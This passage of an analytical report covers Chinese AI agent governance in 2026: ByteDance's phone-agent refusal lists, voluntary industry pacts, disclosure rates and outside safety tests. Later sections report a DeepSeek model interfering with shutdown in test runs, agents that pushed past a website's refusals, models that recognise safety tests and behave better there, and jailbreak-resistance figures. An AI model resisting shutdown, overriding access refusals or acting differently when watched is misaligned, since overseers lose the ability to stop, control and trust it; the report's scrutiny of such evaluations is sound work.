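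ByteDance tried again on September 14, 2026, with a consumer version and a set of rules called the Screen Automation Execution Protocol. The rules let a developer refuse all automation in its app or forbid only certain actions, such as taking screenshots, simulating input or changing content, according to *豆包手机公布拒绝操作应用清单* (罗, 2026). For the first 30 days, the assistant could operate only the phone's own apps, those of ZTE and ByteDance, and a few others whose developers had agreed.

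When that period ended on October 14, ByteDance published a list of 151 apps that the assistant would not operate. Tencent and its associated companies accounted for 65, Alibaba's group for 23, the video company Kuaishou's for 14 and the delivery company Meituan's for 11. *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (吕, 2026) reports that the list also included banks, telecom operators, DeepSeek and Kimi. Other outlets counted 153 or 155 apps. People can still use all these apps by hand on the phone.

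By October 22, the list had grown to 166 entries, with 22 new apps, including the taxi service Didi and Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy. ByteDance now also restricts the assistant in banking, payment, lending and other financial apps without waiting for the companies to refuse, according to 凤凰网's *豆包手机“拒绝清单”增至166款* (2026).

For most other apps, the assistant may proceed unless the developer objects. This spares ByteDance from negotiating with thousands of developers. But a small clinic with a booking app may never have heard of the protocol, so its silence is poor evidence of consent. Developers can refuse at any time, and ByteDance promises to act promptly when they do.

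### Security reasons and business reasons

Banks have the strongest security case for restricting agents. They need to know that a customer authorised a transfer, and a tap from an agent can look identical to a tap from the customer. A mistake could empty an account, and the bank, ByteDance and the customer might all blame each other. ByteDance restricted its agent's use of financial apps even though this made the product less useful, which is good evidence that the danger is real.

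WeChat also has a good reason to object, since its chats contain messages from people who never chose to let Doubao read them. Shopping apps have to deal with mistaken orders and refunds. In games, a program that plays for its owner is cheating. Some owners of the new phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, reported that Tencent's game *Honor of Kings* had logged them out. Tencent bans unauthorised third-party software in its games.

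Security is a weaker explanation for some other entries on the list. Tencent refused access to the music app Kugou, where the worst likely accident is an unwanted song or subscription. DeepSeek and Kimi store private conversations, but they also compete with Doubao, which could send them a user's question and show the answer without the user opening their apps. Guo Tianxiang, an analyst at the research firm IDC quoted by 界面新闻, thinks every company involved wants to keep control.

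Alibaba and Tencent have a lot to lose if people stop opening their apps. Someone who asks Doubao for the cheapest phone charger may still buy it on Taobao but will see fewer of Taobao's recommendations and advertisements. Caixin calls ByteDance's phone a "system-level entry point" that works across apps. Whoever controls it can influence which shop or taxi service a person uses.

Tencent prefers to let developers decide which services an agent can use. In June 2026, WeChat began letting the developers of mini-programs, small apps inside WeChat, connect them to AI, either by authorising the AI to use an existing service or by building a special interface for it. This gives Tencent a central position, but it also improves security. A restaurant can let an agent book a table without giving it access to customer complaints or refunds, which an agent that reads the whole screen may see.

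Security seems a sufficient reason to block agents from banking, private messages and payments. For music, video and rival AI apps, the commercial reasons are probably stronger, though Tencent and Alibaba have not explained their refusals. A fairer arrangement would let agents perform harmless tasks, such as searching for a song, and require a person to handle money and private messages. ByteDance's protocol already lets developers set limits by page and by action, so companies that block agents entirely could have chosen narrower limits.

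On November 6, 2026, China's industry ministry required phones, tablets and wearable devices with built-in agents to pass agent tests before receiving network approval. Agents on these devices should also carry a unique identity code, according to 每日经济新闻's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). If apps can read that code, a bank can tell an agent from a customer and ask for confirmation only when necessary. But Tencent and Alibaba could also use it to block every agent except their own.

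## Joint pacts among developers

On November 4, 2026, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance helped launch a self-discipline pact for AI agents. A self-discipline pact is a voluntary set of rules that companies sign under an industry body, usually one close to a ministry. Three weeks earlier, ByteDance had listed the apps that barred its phone agent, many of them from Tencent and Alibaba. Self-discipline pacts existed long before chatbots. The CECC, a US congressional commission that monitors China, has published a translation of an early one, *Public Pledge of Self-Regulation and Professional Ethics for China's Internet Industry* (2002).

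### What a firm loses by acting alone

A firm that restricts its model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Suppose, using invented figures, that firms A and B each expect to earn 100 million yuan from their next model. Limiting the model's hacking ability costs 5 million in testing and filtering. If only one firm does it, customers worth 20 million move to the other. Each unrestricted model also leads to attacks that cost each firm 15 million in repairs, compensation and lost trust.

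| Earnings in million yuan | B restricts its model | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A restricts its model | A 95, B 95 | A 60, B 105 |
| A doesn't | A 105, B 60 | A 70, B 70 |

A earns 10 million more by leaving its model unrestricted, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore leave their models unrestricted and earn 70 million each, although each would have earned 95 million if both had restricted their models.

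A pact solves this problem if both firms keep it. But signing doesn't change the payoffs in the table, so either firm can still gain 10 million by breaking its promise. A fine of 30 million would make cheating unprofitable if the chance of detection were above one in three.

The firms could also keep to the pact without fines if each could see what the other was doing. If A noticed B cheating and responded by dropping its own restrictions, B would earn 70 million from each later model instead of 95 million. B would gain 10 million from one hidden breach, then lose 25 million on the next release. A firm about to run out of money might still cheat for the 10 million.

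A pact can also fail because a company stays outside it. If a third company sold an unrestricted model and took 20 million in business from each signer, A and B would earn 60 million each, but either could earn at least 70 million by leaving the pact. A free open-weight model from a non-signer could have the same effect.

Firms have reason to adopt some restrictions even without a pact. In this example, a firm that would lose less than 10 million in customers by acting alone is better off restricting its model whatever its rival does. The real loss may well be small, since most programmers have no use for a model that can attack other people's software. This could be one reason why Tencent, Moonshot and MiniMax each limited their models' hacking abilities in late 2026 without a joint agreement.

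Those limits and DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights came within about six weeks of one another, but there is no public evidence that the four companies coordinated them. Tencent opened Hy4 on the day of the November launch, but the new rules concern agents, and their security clause doesn't limit a model's hacking ability. The companies watch each other's releases, so one announcement may have encouraged the next.

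### Trouble that crosses company borders

An agent that books a trip may run on one company's model, look up the route on another's map and pay through a third. Wu Hequan, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, explains in 崔's *智能体安全互联有了自律公约* (2026) that an agent may repeatedly call tools, other models and other agents during a single task. If each of a task's ten steps works 99% of the time and failures are independent, the whole task succeeds only about 90% of the time.

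A company can't find all of these failures by testing only its own step. When several systems work together, an agent may exceed its permissions or pass on incomplete information even if each part works properly, according to *智能体自律公约发布，跨系统协作重视信任与安全* (2026), a commentary from the Chinese business-data company 天眼查. The commentary recommends joint tests.

Companies can also benefit from sharing warnings. A company that discovers a malicious plugin can alert every other company that uses it. But doing so means admitting that it was affected and helping its competitors without getting anything in return, so each company has some reason to keep quiet. A pact can make the exchange mutual. It can also establish whom to call, which might have shortened the Amap incident.

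### A hand in the rules

Companies may also join a pact to influence regulation. In 2023, Baidu and others lobbied over the CAC's draft rules for chatbots. Through a pact, companies can help write the first version of such rules.

深演智能 (Shenyan Zhineng), a founder of the November pact, sells software that helps companies make decisions. Its platform already checks agents' identities, limits what they may do and reviews their output. Its chief technology officer said with unusual openness that the company's own product standard had become part of the industry's common rules, according to 界面新闻's *《智能体发展自律公约》乌镇发布，深演智能成为发起单位* (2026). The statement is partly an advertisement, but the company does have an advantage. If a rule requires identity checks, a company that already has them has little to do, while its competitors may have to build them.

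Chinese companies can hardly use pacts to avoid government involvement, because the government asks for the pacts. On May 8, 2026, the CAC, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines on AI agents, as Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports. They acted because agents were quickly changing how people work and live, according to the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China. One task in the guidelines is to strengthen industry self-discipline, and the November pact carries out that task, according to 快科技's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026).

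### The AI Safety Commitments of 2024

Some Chinese companies first tried to work with American ones. On September 6, 2024, Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu announced that they were developing security standards for language models with Microsoft, Google and Meta through the World Digital Technology Academy, a group based in Geneva. The standards were meant to reduce risks such as data leaks and tampering with models, according to GZERO Media's *American and Chinese companies set new standards*.

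In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a broader set of promises, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). The alliance has its secretariat at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The signers included Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, Ant Group, 360, ByteDance's Volcano Engine, DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. Moonshot was not among the first 17.

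The signers wanted to seize the opportunities of AI and called self-discipline "key to earning the trust of the global community". They made six commitments:

- to appoint someone responsible for safety, set up a specialist team and manage risks from development to use
- to have experts attack a model in tests before every release or update
- to protect training data from deliberate corruption, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it
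- to monitor their systems, run regular penetration tests and prepare for incidents
- to tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries
- to study the risks of new uses, such as agents and robots, and share the findings

The promise to test before release goes further than the national standard for filing, which requires a new assessment only after important updates. But the text focuses the testing of large models on reasoning, decision-making and performance in fields such as medicine, finance and law, so a firm could do all of it without finding out whether its model can attack a network.

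The commitments also let each company set its own "realistic safety risk baselines", so two signers could choose very different limits and both comply. In the example of firms A and B, neither could accuse the other of cheating, because they would not have agreed on what counts as cheating.

Signers promised "appropriate" safety measures for open-weight models. DeepSeek's risk policy shows what one signer considers appropriate, but it came two years after DeepSeek signed.

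Within weeks of promising encryption and access controls under the pact, DeepSeek left users' chats in an open database. The commitments place signers under "the oversight of all stakeholders", but include no procedure for complaints and no consequence for breaking them.

### The revision of 2025

On July 26, 2025, CAICT presented a new version at the World AI Conference in Shanghai with partners including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The signatories were now members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a research network that includes CAICT. CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025) has seven commitments, including a new one on international cooperation, public education and training.

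The revision also includes a promise to assess how people might misuse advanced AI and to prevent misuse in "high-risk scenarios". This comes closer to covering cyberattacks and biological weapons, though the text names neither. The drafters removed the 2024 version's request that companies look for "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots, and the 2025 version mentions neither agents nor loss of control. A year later, the industry was signing separate pacts about agents.

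The Chinese text describes self-discipline as essential for gaining the trust of society (社会信任), while the English text refers to the trust of "the international community". Chinese companies have good reason to want both kinds of trust, since they need permission to operate at home and hope that developers abroad will adopt their models. Four winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, attended the conference session, and CAICT reported that foreign colleagues had praised the companies' voluntary commitments.

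CAICT also promised to work with the signers on disclosure and testing. This would give the pact a check that the 2024 text lacked, but the promise does not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a company that failed.

### Personal information and agents

The Internet Society of China released a pact on AI agents and personal information in Beijing on July 13, 2026. Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies were the first to sign it, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). The pact is meant to standardise how agents collect, process and use personal data. The society released another pact for mini-programs the same day, which Tencent, Ant Group and Baidu also signed.

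State policy and the spread of agents prompted the data pact. It was meant to fill a gap in the rules for agents and to meet the 15th Five-Year Plan's demand for safe and controllable AI, according to 凤凰网科技's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). Officials from China's industry ministry and market regulator attended the launch, and CAICT's chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the pact's contents, according to 雷峰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 31家企业共促AI生态规范* (2026).

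Wei told the signers to control risks when they collect, store and process data. The Personal Information Protection Law already requires much of this. The reported duties are general, and a pact would add more if it settled questions specific to agents, such as whether an agent that reads a user's screen may store messages from the user's friends.

### A pact on payments

On August 24, 2026, the Payment and Clearing Association of China issued a stricter pact with guidance from the central bank. Some of its members had begun to let AI agents handle payments, but the industry had no common standard and asked for one, according to 新华网's *中国支付清算协会发布《智能体支付应用自律公约》* (2026).

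Under the pact, banks should develop a practice called "know your agent", similar to their existing "know your customer" duty to establish who their customers are. They must also agree with each user on what the agent may do, set transaction limits and offer an easy way to switch it off. A limit caps how much a thief can take, though it doesn't prevent theft. If an agent may spend 500 yuan a day, a criminal who controls it for three days can take at most 1,500 yuan.

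The association distinguishes agents that only help with a payment from those that start one by themselves. Before offering an agent that starts payments, a member must report it to the association, test it, and prepare human support, monitoring and a way to reverse mistakes. For example, a member would have to report an agent that reorders coffee whenever the cupboard is nearly empty, but not one that fills in a coffee order and waits for the user's approval. The payments analyst Wang Pengbo said in 第一财经's *防范AI支付风险，智能体支付应用自律公约落地* (2026) that most agents still only assist. Wang also thinks companies needed common rules because they disagreed about who was responsible when something went wrong.

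Reporting an agent tells somebody outside the company that it exists, but doesn't amount to getting approval for it. The association also has more influence than most industry bodies. Only licensed institutions may run the core parts of a payment service, so a member that ignored a pact backed by the central bank would take a considerable risk.

### The Wuzhen convention

The founders of the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development released the pact on November 4, 2026, in Wuzhen, a town near Shanghai, at the annual summit of the World Internet Conference, an international body that China founded. The China Federation of Internet Societies organised the work, and CAICT drafted the text with companies.

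The pact had 20 founders, including CAICT. Chinese press reports name 19, among them Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi, 360, QiAnXin and two ByteDance businesses, Douyin and Volcano Engine. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax are not among the 19, so at most one of them can be a founder. The focus on platform firms makes some sense for a pact about agents, since these firms own the apps in which agents work. But the start-ups make models that people use to build agents, so their absence leaves a large part of the industry outside the pact.

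ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the eight measures in English. Four concern trust between agents, security, governance and users' rights. The others concern shared infrastructure, interoperability (the ability of different companies' agents to work together), use in industry and wide access, so about half of the convention is about spreading the use of agents. 每日经济新闻's *华为、阿里等20家单位：共建智能体互联基础设施 加速智能体赋能千行百业* (2026) reports that one clause calls for cheaper tools and for building agents into existing production systems.

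The security clause is the most relevant to the failures of 2026. Founders are to improve risk assessment, monitoring, control of agents' behaviour and automatic cut-offs. They are to "strive" to ensure that models, plugins and skills (packaged instructions for agents) come from reliable sources. They also promise to build ways to share information about risks and deal with them together. The clause names the dangers of unauthorised actions, privacy leaks and loss of control, which had disappeared from the 2025 commitments.

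Under the governance clause, founders are to develop tests of whether agents follow the law. They also agree to oppose the use of agents for black-market business and "algorithmic exploitation", which usually means using software to squeeze workers or customers (每日经济新闻, *华为、阿里等20家单位：共同抵制利用智能体实施算法压榨、黑灰产等行为*, 2026).

The clause on interoperability could affect ByteDance's phone agent. Founders promise to lower the barriers between agents "in an orderly way", through open cooperation and equal consultation, while respecting each other's legitimate rights. ByteDance could cite the promise to lower barriers when asking Tencent to let the agent into more apps, and Tencent could refuse by citing its rights. The clause gives the two companies a reason to negotiate but doesn't settle whether Tencent has to grant access.

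The same forum launched a platform for registering and looking up agents' identities. It also issued an initiative calling for "open, non-discriminatory, transparent" international standards, according to 央广网's *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”* (2026). The CAC had proposed much the same programme in July, according to CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents*. Ao Li, a vice-president of CAICT, told 崔 that connections between different companies' agents were still in technical trials.

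### The pacts side by side

| Pact | Organiser | Signers | Main duties | Checks | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Commitments, December 2024 | China AI Industry Alliance | 17 companies at first | Safety teams, tests before release, security of data and systems, openness | "Oversight of all stakeholders" | None in the text |
| Revised commitments, July 2025 | China AI Safety and Development Association, led by CAICT | Members of the association | Much the same, plus prevention of misuse and international cooperation | CAICT promises disclosure and testing | None in the text |
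| Personal information and agents, July 2026 | Internet Society of China | 31 companies at first | Risk controls for collecting, storing and processing data | None reported | None reported |
| Agent payments, August 2026 | Payment and Clearing Association of China | Applies to members that handle agent payments | Identification of agents, clear authorisation, spending limits | Report and tests before launch | None reported |
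| Wuzhen convention, November 2026 | China Federation of Internet Societies | 20 founders | Eight measures, about half of them on security and users' rights | Supervision by industry bodies and the public | None reported |

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and Volcano Engine signed the 2024 commitments, the data pact and the Wuzhen convention. Moonshot was not an original signatory of the 2024 commitments, and its limits on Kimi K3.1 Pro show that a company can restrict a model without a pact. But the makers of the strongest downloadable models are less closely tied to the pacts than the platform firms are.

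### The company visits of June 2026

In the months before Wuzhen, the World Internet Conference's AI committee visited six of its members to see how they managed risks. The six were Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and the security firms 360, QiAnXin and DBAPPSecurity, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Mobilizes Tech Champions to Standardize State-Managed Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). The committee reported its findings around the beginning of June.

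The visitors looked at how the companies identified risks and organised their governance. They reported that the companies managed safety from training to public use, with internal assessments, content filters and red teams (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses). The committee is using the findings to draft international guidance on managing AI risks. At least five of the six companies later helped found the Wuzhen convention.

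ChinaTechNews calls the visits a "sweeping inspection" and presents them as political control. The article is openly hostile and contrasts China with an American market where competition supposedly produces safety. The facts it reports are milder. A conference committee visited its own members, and the article mentions no company that did badly. The visits may have been a good way to collect useful methods, but they would be a weak inspection, since the committee chose companies it already worked with and visited none of the leading model start-ups.

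### Objections to the pacts

The Wuzhen convention contains many vague duties. A founder that promises to improve its monitoring can claim success after almost any change. A stricter clause might require a company to stop an agent after 50 refusals from the same website and to notify the website's owner within 24 hours. An outsider could then check whether the company had kept its promise.

Another objection is that the state directs the pacts. CAICT, which belongs to a ministry's research system, led or helped with four of the five in the table, and the central bank guided the other. A deputy head of the CAC, Wang Jingtao, spoke at the Wuzhen forum. The term "self-discipline" therefore overstates the developers' independence, and the pacts are unlikely to protect users from the state. The data pact, for example, was a response to a government plan, and there is little reason to expect it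 to limit what the security services can demand.

State backing may still make companies more likely to keep their promises. Alibaba and Tencent need regulators' goodwill whenever they file a new service, so they have reason to take a pact seriously even if it sets no fine for breaking it. This pressure applies only to failures that officials notice and care about.

The lack of penalties is the hardest objection to answer. The Tianyancha commentary notes that the Wuzhen convention has no binding force and that its effect depends on whether companies build the rules into their products. In the example of A and B, a pact without fines works only if each firm can see what the other does. The Wuzhen founders agree to supervision by industry bodies and the public, but the public can't see an agent's logs, and the signers decide whether to publish results.

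The heads of American companies including Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia signed a similar accord at the White House on September 29, 2026. President Trump called it morally binding. It is voluntary too, and has no penalties, according to 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026). But it names hacking, biological and chemical threats, and provides for independent outside reviewers and a committee of independent directors to make sure the company fixes any problems. The Chinese pacts would be stronger with both, and neither would require a new law.

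### Shared standards and binding rules

Defenders of the pacts argue that agents need common standards before anyone can control them properly. If 20 companies had to agree in pairs on how to recognise each other's agents, they would need 190 agreements. With a common standard, each company would adapt its systems only once. Ao expects public registration of agents to lower the cost of connecting them. Chen Liang, a vice-president of Ant Group, argued at the Wuzhen forum that agents will spread only as far as people can trust them with a task, and that this trust requires clear identity, authorisation and responsibility.

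This argument is strong for the parts of the convention on identity and interoperability, because every company gains from using the same format and has little reason to cheat. It is weaker for costly restrictions, because a company that limits its agent while a rival doesn't is still in firm A's position, even if both use the same format for identity codes.

Defenders also hope that pacts will lead to binding rules, and there is some evidence for this. The 2024 commitments asked companies to set up safety teams, and in April 2026 the government required AI companies to have ethics committees. The industry ministry's rule on identity codes for agents came only two days after the Wuzhen launch, so the ministry must have prepared it earlier and the convention can't have caused it. More likely, officials and companies had been working on the same ideas, and the companies that signed had a head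 start.

A pact may also matter in court before it becomes law, because judges consider whether a company could have foreseen a danger. A company that helped found the Wuzhen convention has publicly acknowledged that agents can exceed their permissions and that automatic cut-offs are a sensible precaution. If its agent later had no cut-off and emptied a customer's account, the company would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the accident.

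Without waiting for a law or judgment, the convention's organisers could strengthen it by borrowing from the payments pact and requiring founders to report each new kind of agent and its test results to the federation before launch. Someone outside the company would then at least know what to ask about when an agent misbehaved.

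## Checking whether the work is done

Without access to a developer's logs or release meetings, outsiders can still look at what the company publishes, what other people find when they test its models, and what it does after something goes wrong. Each of these can mislead on its own. A company can publish only its good results, a tester can choose an unsuitable test, and an incident can go unnoticed outside the company.

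### Safety results for 857 models

In October 2026, SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reported that Chinese developers had published safety test results for only 3.6% of their models, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, by Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun.

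| Safety disclosure | Releases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| Result published only after launch | 22 | 2.6% |
| Probably some disclosure, but no result for a specific model | 13 | 1.5% |
| None found | 813 | 94.9% |

SemiAnalysis reported a total of 31 releases with results, so the second and third rows come from subtraction. A release counted only if the researchers could match a published safety evaluation to that specific model. The rule is strict but sensible, because customers can't learn how a particular model did from a company's general statement that it tests its models.

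Counting each variant as a separate release makes firms that release many small variants look worse. If a company publishes a model in eight sizes and reports results only for the largest, it is counted as disclosing results for one release in eight, even if all eight models behave similarly. Alibaba has released more than 460 Qwen models, which could be over half of the 857, but the two counts may use different rules.

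If only one release in ten was a major new model, and all the published safety results were for major models, there would be about 86 major models. Even under these generous assumptions, only 36% of them had a published result, and only 10% had one by launch.

Including 2021 and 2022, when few people outside the field used such models, also lowers the share. The count ended before Tencent published Hy4's system card and MiniMax described what M4 could do. It covers only Chinese firms, so finding out whether American ones do better would require applying the same rules to Google or Meta, which also release small variants.

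### Tests that stay private

The companies could have tested many of the 813 models privately. They almost certainly did so for some, because filing requires a security assessment whose results stay private.

Private testing is a good explanation for the missing results on forbidden content, but a weaker one for those on hacking, biological weapons or loss of control, which the required assessment doesn't measure. MiniMax's account of M4 shows that at least one company examines hacking ability before a release, but there is no similar evidence for most other companies.

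Some people also think Chinese firms are discouraged from publishing, but the evidence is indirect. *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) reports that Chinese technology companies refused to meet congressional advisers on a fact-finding trip in the summer of 2026. Observers saw the refusal as part of a new Chinese approach to technology diplomacy. The visit came while the United States was accusing Moonshot of improperly using Anthropic's models, so a company might well have feared that anything it admitted would be quoted in Washington.

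But refusing to meet foreign politicians is different from hiding test results from customers. An unwritten ban on publishing results seems unlikely, because Tencent, MiniMax and DeepSeek all published something about dangerous abilities in late 2026, and there is no sign that officials objected. A simpler explanation is that no Chinese rule requires a company to publish its results, and a bad result could reduce its sales. The companies that signed the joint commitments of 2024 promised to tell the public about their models' risks, but nobody penalises a signer that doesn't.

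### What transparency indexes measure

Several organisations compare developers' disclosures using a fixed list of questions. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) looks at how a company built and tested its model. Its December 2025 *DeepSeek Transparency Report* includes DeepSeek's statements about its training data and the assessors' comments on what is missing.

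DeepSeek disclosed that it had crawled the web for the data used in the last part of its V3 model's initial training. It said that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have learned from them indirectly, but that it hadn't deliberately added such material in that phase. The assessors found that this clarified how DeepSeek got its data, but noted that the company didn't distinguish between pages it had crawled and existing public datasets, such as e-book datasets.

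The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, examines safety tests more directly. Its *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records, for each company and each danger, what the tests covered, which methods the company used, whether it had set a threshold and where it published the results. One company's entry on biological and chemical risks lists four sets of questions, including a text-only test of virology. The entry also shows that the company had set no threshold for these risks, so readers can see the scores but not which score would have stopped the release.

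The institute also records whether the company ran its final tests on the version it released. This matters because developers often continue training after their first safety tests. A model that refused dangerous requests in March may answer them in April if its developer has since trained it to be more helpful.

A high score on such an index means a company has explained itself well, but its model may still be unsafe. A developer could earn full marks for a detailed report of alarming results. The indexes also go out of date quickly. Moonshot has released K2.6, K3 and K3.1 Pro since the institute compiled its November 2025 sheet.

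### The same test on Chinese and American models

Outside tests are more useful when the tester runs several developers' models through the same questions. Holistic AI, which sells tools for managing AI risks, did this with five Chinese and two American models. It measured how often each gave a safe answer and how often it resisted jailbreaks, according to TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge*.

| Model | Developer | Safe answers | Jailbreaks resisted |
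|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic (US) | Over 99% | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 (Thinking) | MiniMax | Over 99% | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI (US) | Over 99% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Exp | DeepSeek | 94% | 87% |
| Qwen3 VL 32B Instruct | Alibaba | 94% | 84% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 87% | 32% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct 0905 | Moonshot | 81% | 42% |

The American models and MiniMax M2 all did well, and the Chinese models differed far more from one another than M2 did from Claude. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on this test. So is its developer, since one of Alibaba's models resisted 84% of jailbreaks and another only 32%. This is a good reason for SemiAnalysis to insist on results for specific models.

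QwQ gave safe answers to 87% of plain questions but resisted less than a third of the jailbreaks. Testing it only with plain questions would have made it seem much safer than it was. Most of the questions used for China's filing standard are plain ones.

A fairly good score can also make a model seem safer than it is. The DeepSeek model resists 87% of jailbreak attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 26% against GPT-4.5. Real attempts aren't independent, which could lower these chances, but an attacker can also learn from each failure, which could raise them.

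All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and their successors may be better or worse. The test also measures only what a model will write, not whether an agent built on the model would follow instructions hidden on a web page.

Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation that co-wrote the Shanghai framework of red lines, runs a monitoring platform that can repeat its comparisons as models change. The platform covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. *10 key insights from the frontier ai risk monitoring* describes it as the first platform in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The paper says Concordia built it because developers' own assessments aren't standardised or independently verified, and one-off outside tests don't track changes over time.

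In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on July 19, so changes to the tests could account for part of the severalfold rise in risk indices that it reported in August. The platform is also valuable because Chinese companies can dismiss an American government test as political, but would find that harder with a test from an organisation in Beijing.

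### Interfering with a shutdown

In a test by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model interfered with shutdown in 40% of runs without guardrails and 12% of runs with them.

In this kind of test, the evaluators give a model a task and access to a computer, then let it discover that a program will switch it off. A model that alters the program has interfered with its operators' ability to stop it, whatever its reason. It may have treated the shutdown only as an obstacle to finishing the task, much as Tencent's agents treated Amap's refusals, so the result doesn't prove that it wants to survive.

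Guardrails cut the rate of attempts by about 70%, from 40% to 12%. That is still high for an agent that works all day, and someone who downloads the weights gets a model with the 40% rate unless they add their own guardrails.

The reliability of these percentages depends on the number of runs. If there had been 25 runs with guardrails, 12% would be three attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. With 1,000 runs, the range would narrow to about 10% to 14%. Comparing one model's 12% with another's 8% therefore requires knowing how many runs each figure is based on.

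A model told to finish its task no matter what will probably interfere with a shutdown more often than one told to allow it. To compare DeepSeek's model fairly with an American one, a tester would have to use the same instructions, tools and number of runs for both.

### Figures that outlive their models

In June, The Washington Times (2026) quoted a warning from the CNAS report on Chinese AI that agents based on DeepSeek were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The figure probably comes from CAISI's 2025 tests, in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 tried to leak login details in 37% of cases, compared with an average of 4% for the American models.

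Those tests were sound, but the sentence applies one model's result to a company's products in general. By June 2026, DeepSeek had released V4. A ratio also doesn't show how common the failure is. Failure rates of 12% and 1% differ by a factor of 12, as do rates of 1.2% and 0.1%. Anyone who repeats such a figure should give the model's name, the date and both percentages.

CNAS makes the better point that comparisons should consider what Chinese systems can do, not only how far behind they are. A company whose browser GLM-5.3 can attack is still at risk, even though an American model could do the same six months earlier.

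### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found that several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can recognise tests. Researchers have seen American models do the same.

Recognising tests could greatly improve a model's score. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 24% of the others. The tester would measure a misbehaviour rate of 12%, half the rate that users could expect in situations that don't look like a test. Testers can reduce the problem by making their tests resemble ordinary work, or by reading the model's reasoning for signs that it suspects an evaluation. Neither method is certain to work. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one,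 since a model that misbehaves even in a test it has recognised is unlikely to do better elsewhere.

### After something goes wrong

An incident shows whether a company's precautions work outside a test. The most useful facts are who noticed the problem, how long the company took to fix it, whether it told the people affected, and whether it made changes that outsiders can check.

Outsiders revealed both DeepSeek's open database and its transfer of Korean users' messages. DeepSeek fixed both problems, and anyone with an account can check that it added an opt-out from training. The company repairs specific faults fairly quickly once someone powerful or well informed points them out. These cases give much less reason to think it would find such faults by itself.

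Tencent's record with the Amap incident is similar. Outsiders noticed the agents, and Tencent publicly acknowledged the incident 12 days after their preliminary report. It deserves credit for that, since it could have stayed silent as Alibaba did. But the network controls it promised are inside its own systems, so outsiders will learn whether they work only if its agents misbehave again where outsiders can see it.

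MiniMax disclosed that M4 could attack its infrastructure. The disclosure is better evidence of openness because outsiders could hardly have discovered this themselves, though the company also had a commercial reason to disclose it.

Known incidents are a biased sample. The researchers saw Tencent's agents only because those agents used a website that keeps public records. A rival whose agents behaved just as badly on a private network would appear to have a clean record. A company with no known incidents may be careful, or it may be small, lucky or hard to observe, and an outsider usually can't tell which.

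### The House report of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, two US House committees published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a 50-page report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the investigation looked at where the models came from, how developers trained them and how companies acquired them. It focused on the rental platform Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

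The House Homeland Security Committee explains in the report's foreword that the committees read these companies' documents and internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and consulted AI developers, agencies and academics. Readers can't check the classified briefings. The report's five main findings rest on different kinds of evidence.

| Finding | Main public evidence | What it rests on |
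|---|---|---|
| American companies use Chinese models widely, and the use is hard to track | Three companies' records, download figures | Records |
| Low cost and good performance drive adoption | Companies' statements, a ranking of models | Records and tests |
| Much of China's progress comes from copying American models | Federal investigations | Evidence of copying, then inference about its importance |
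| Beijing uses open weights to make other countries dependent | State plans, subsidies, new licences | Records, then inference about motives |
| The risks are growing | Tests of hacking ability, safeguards and code | Tests, then inference |

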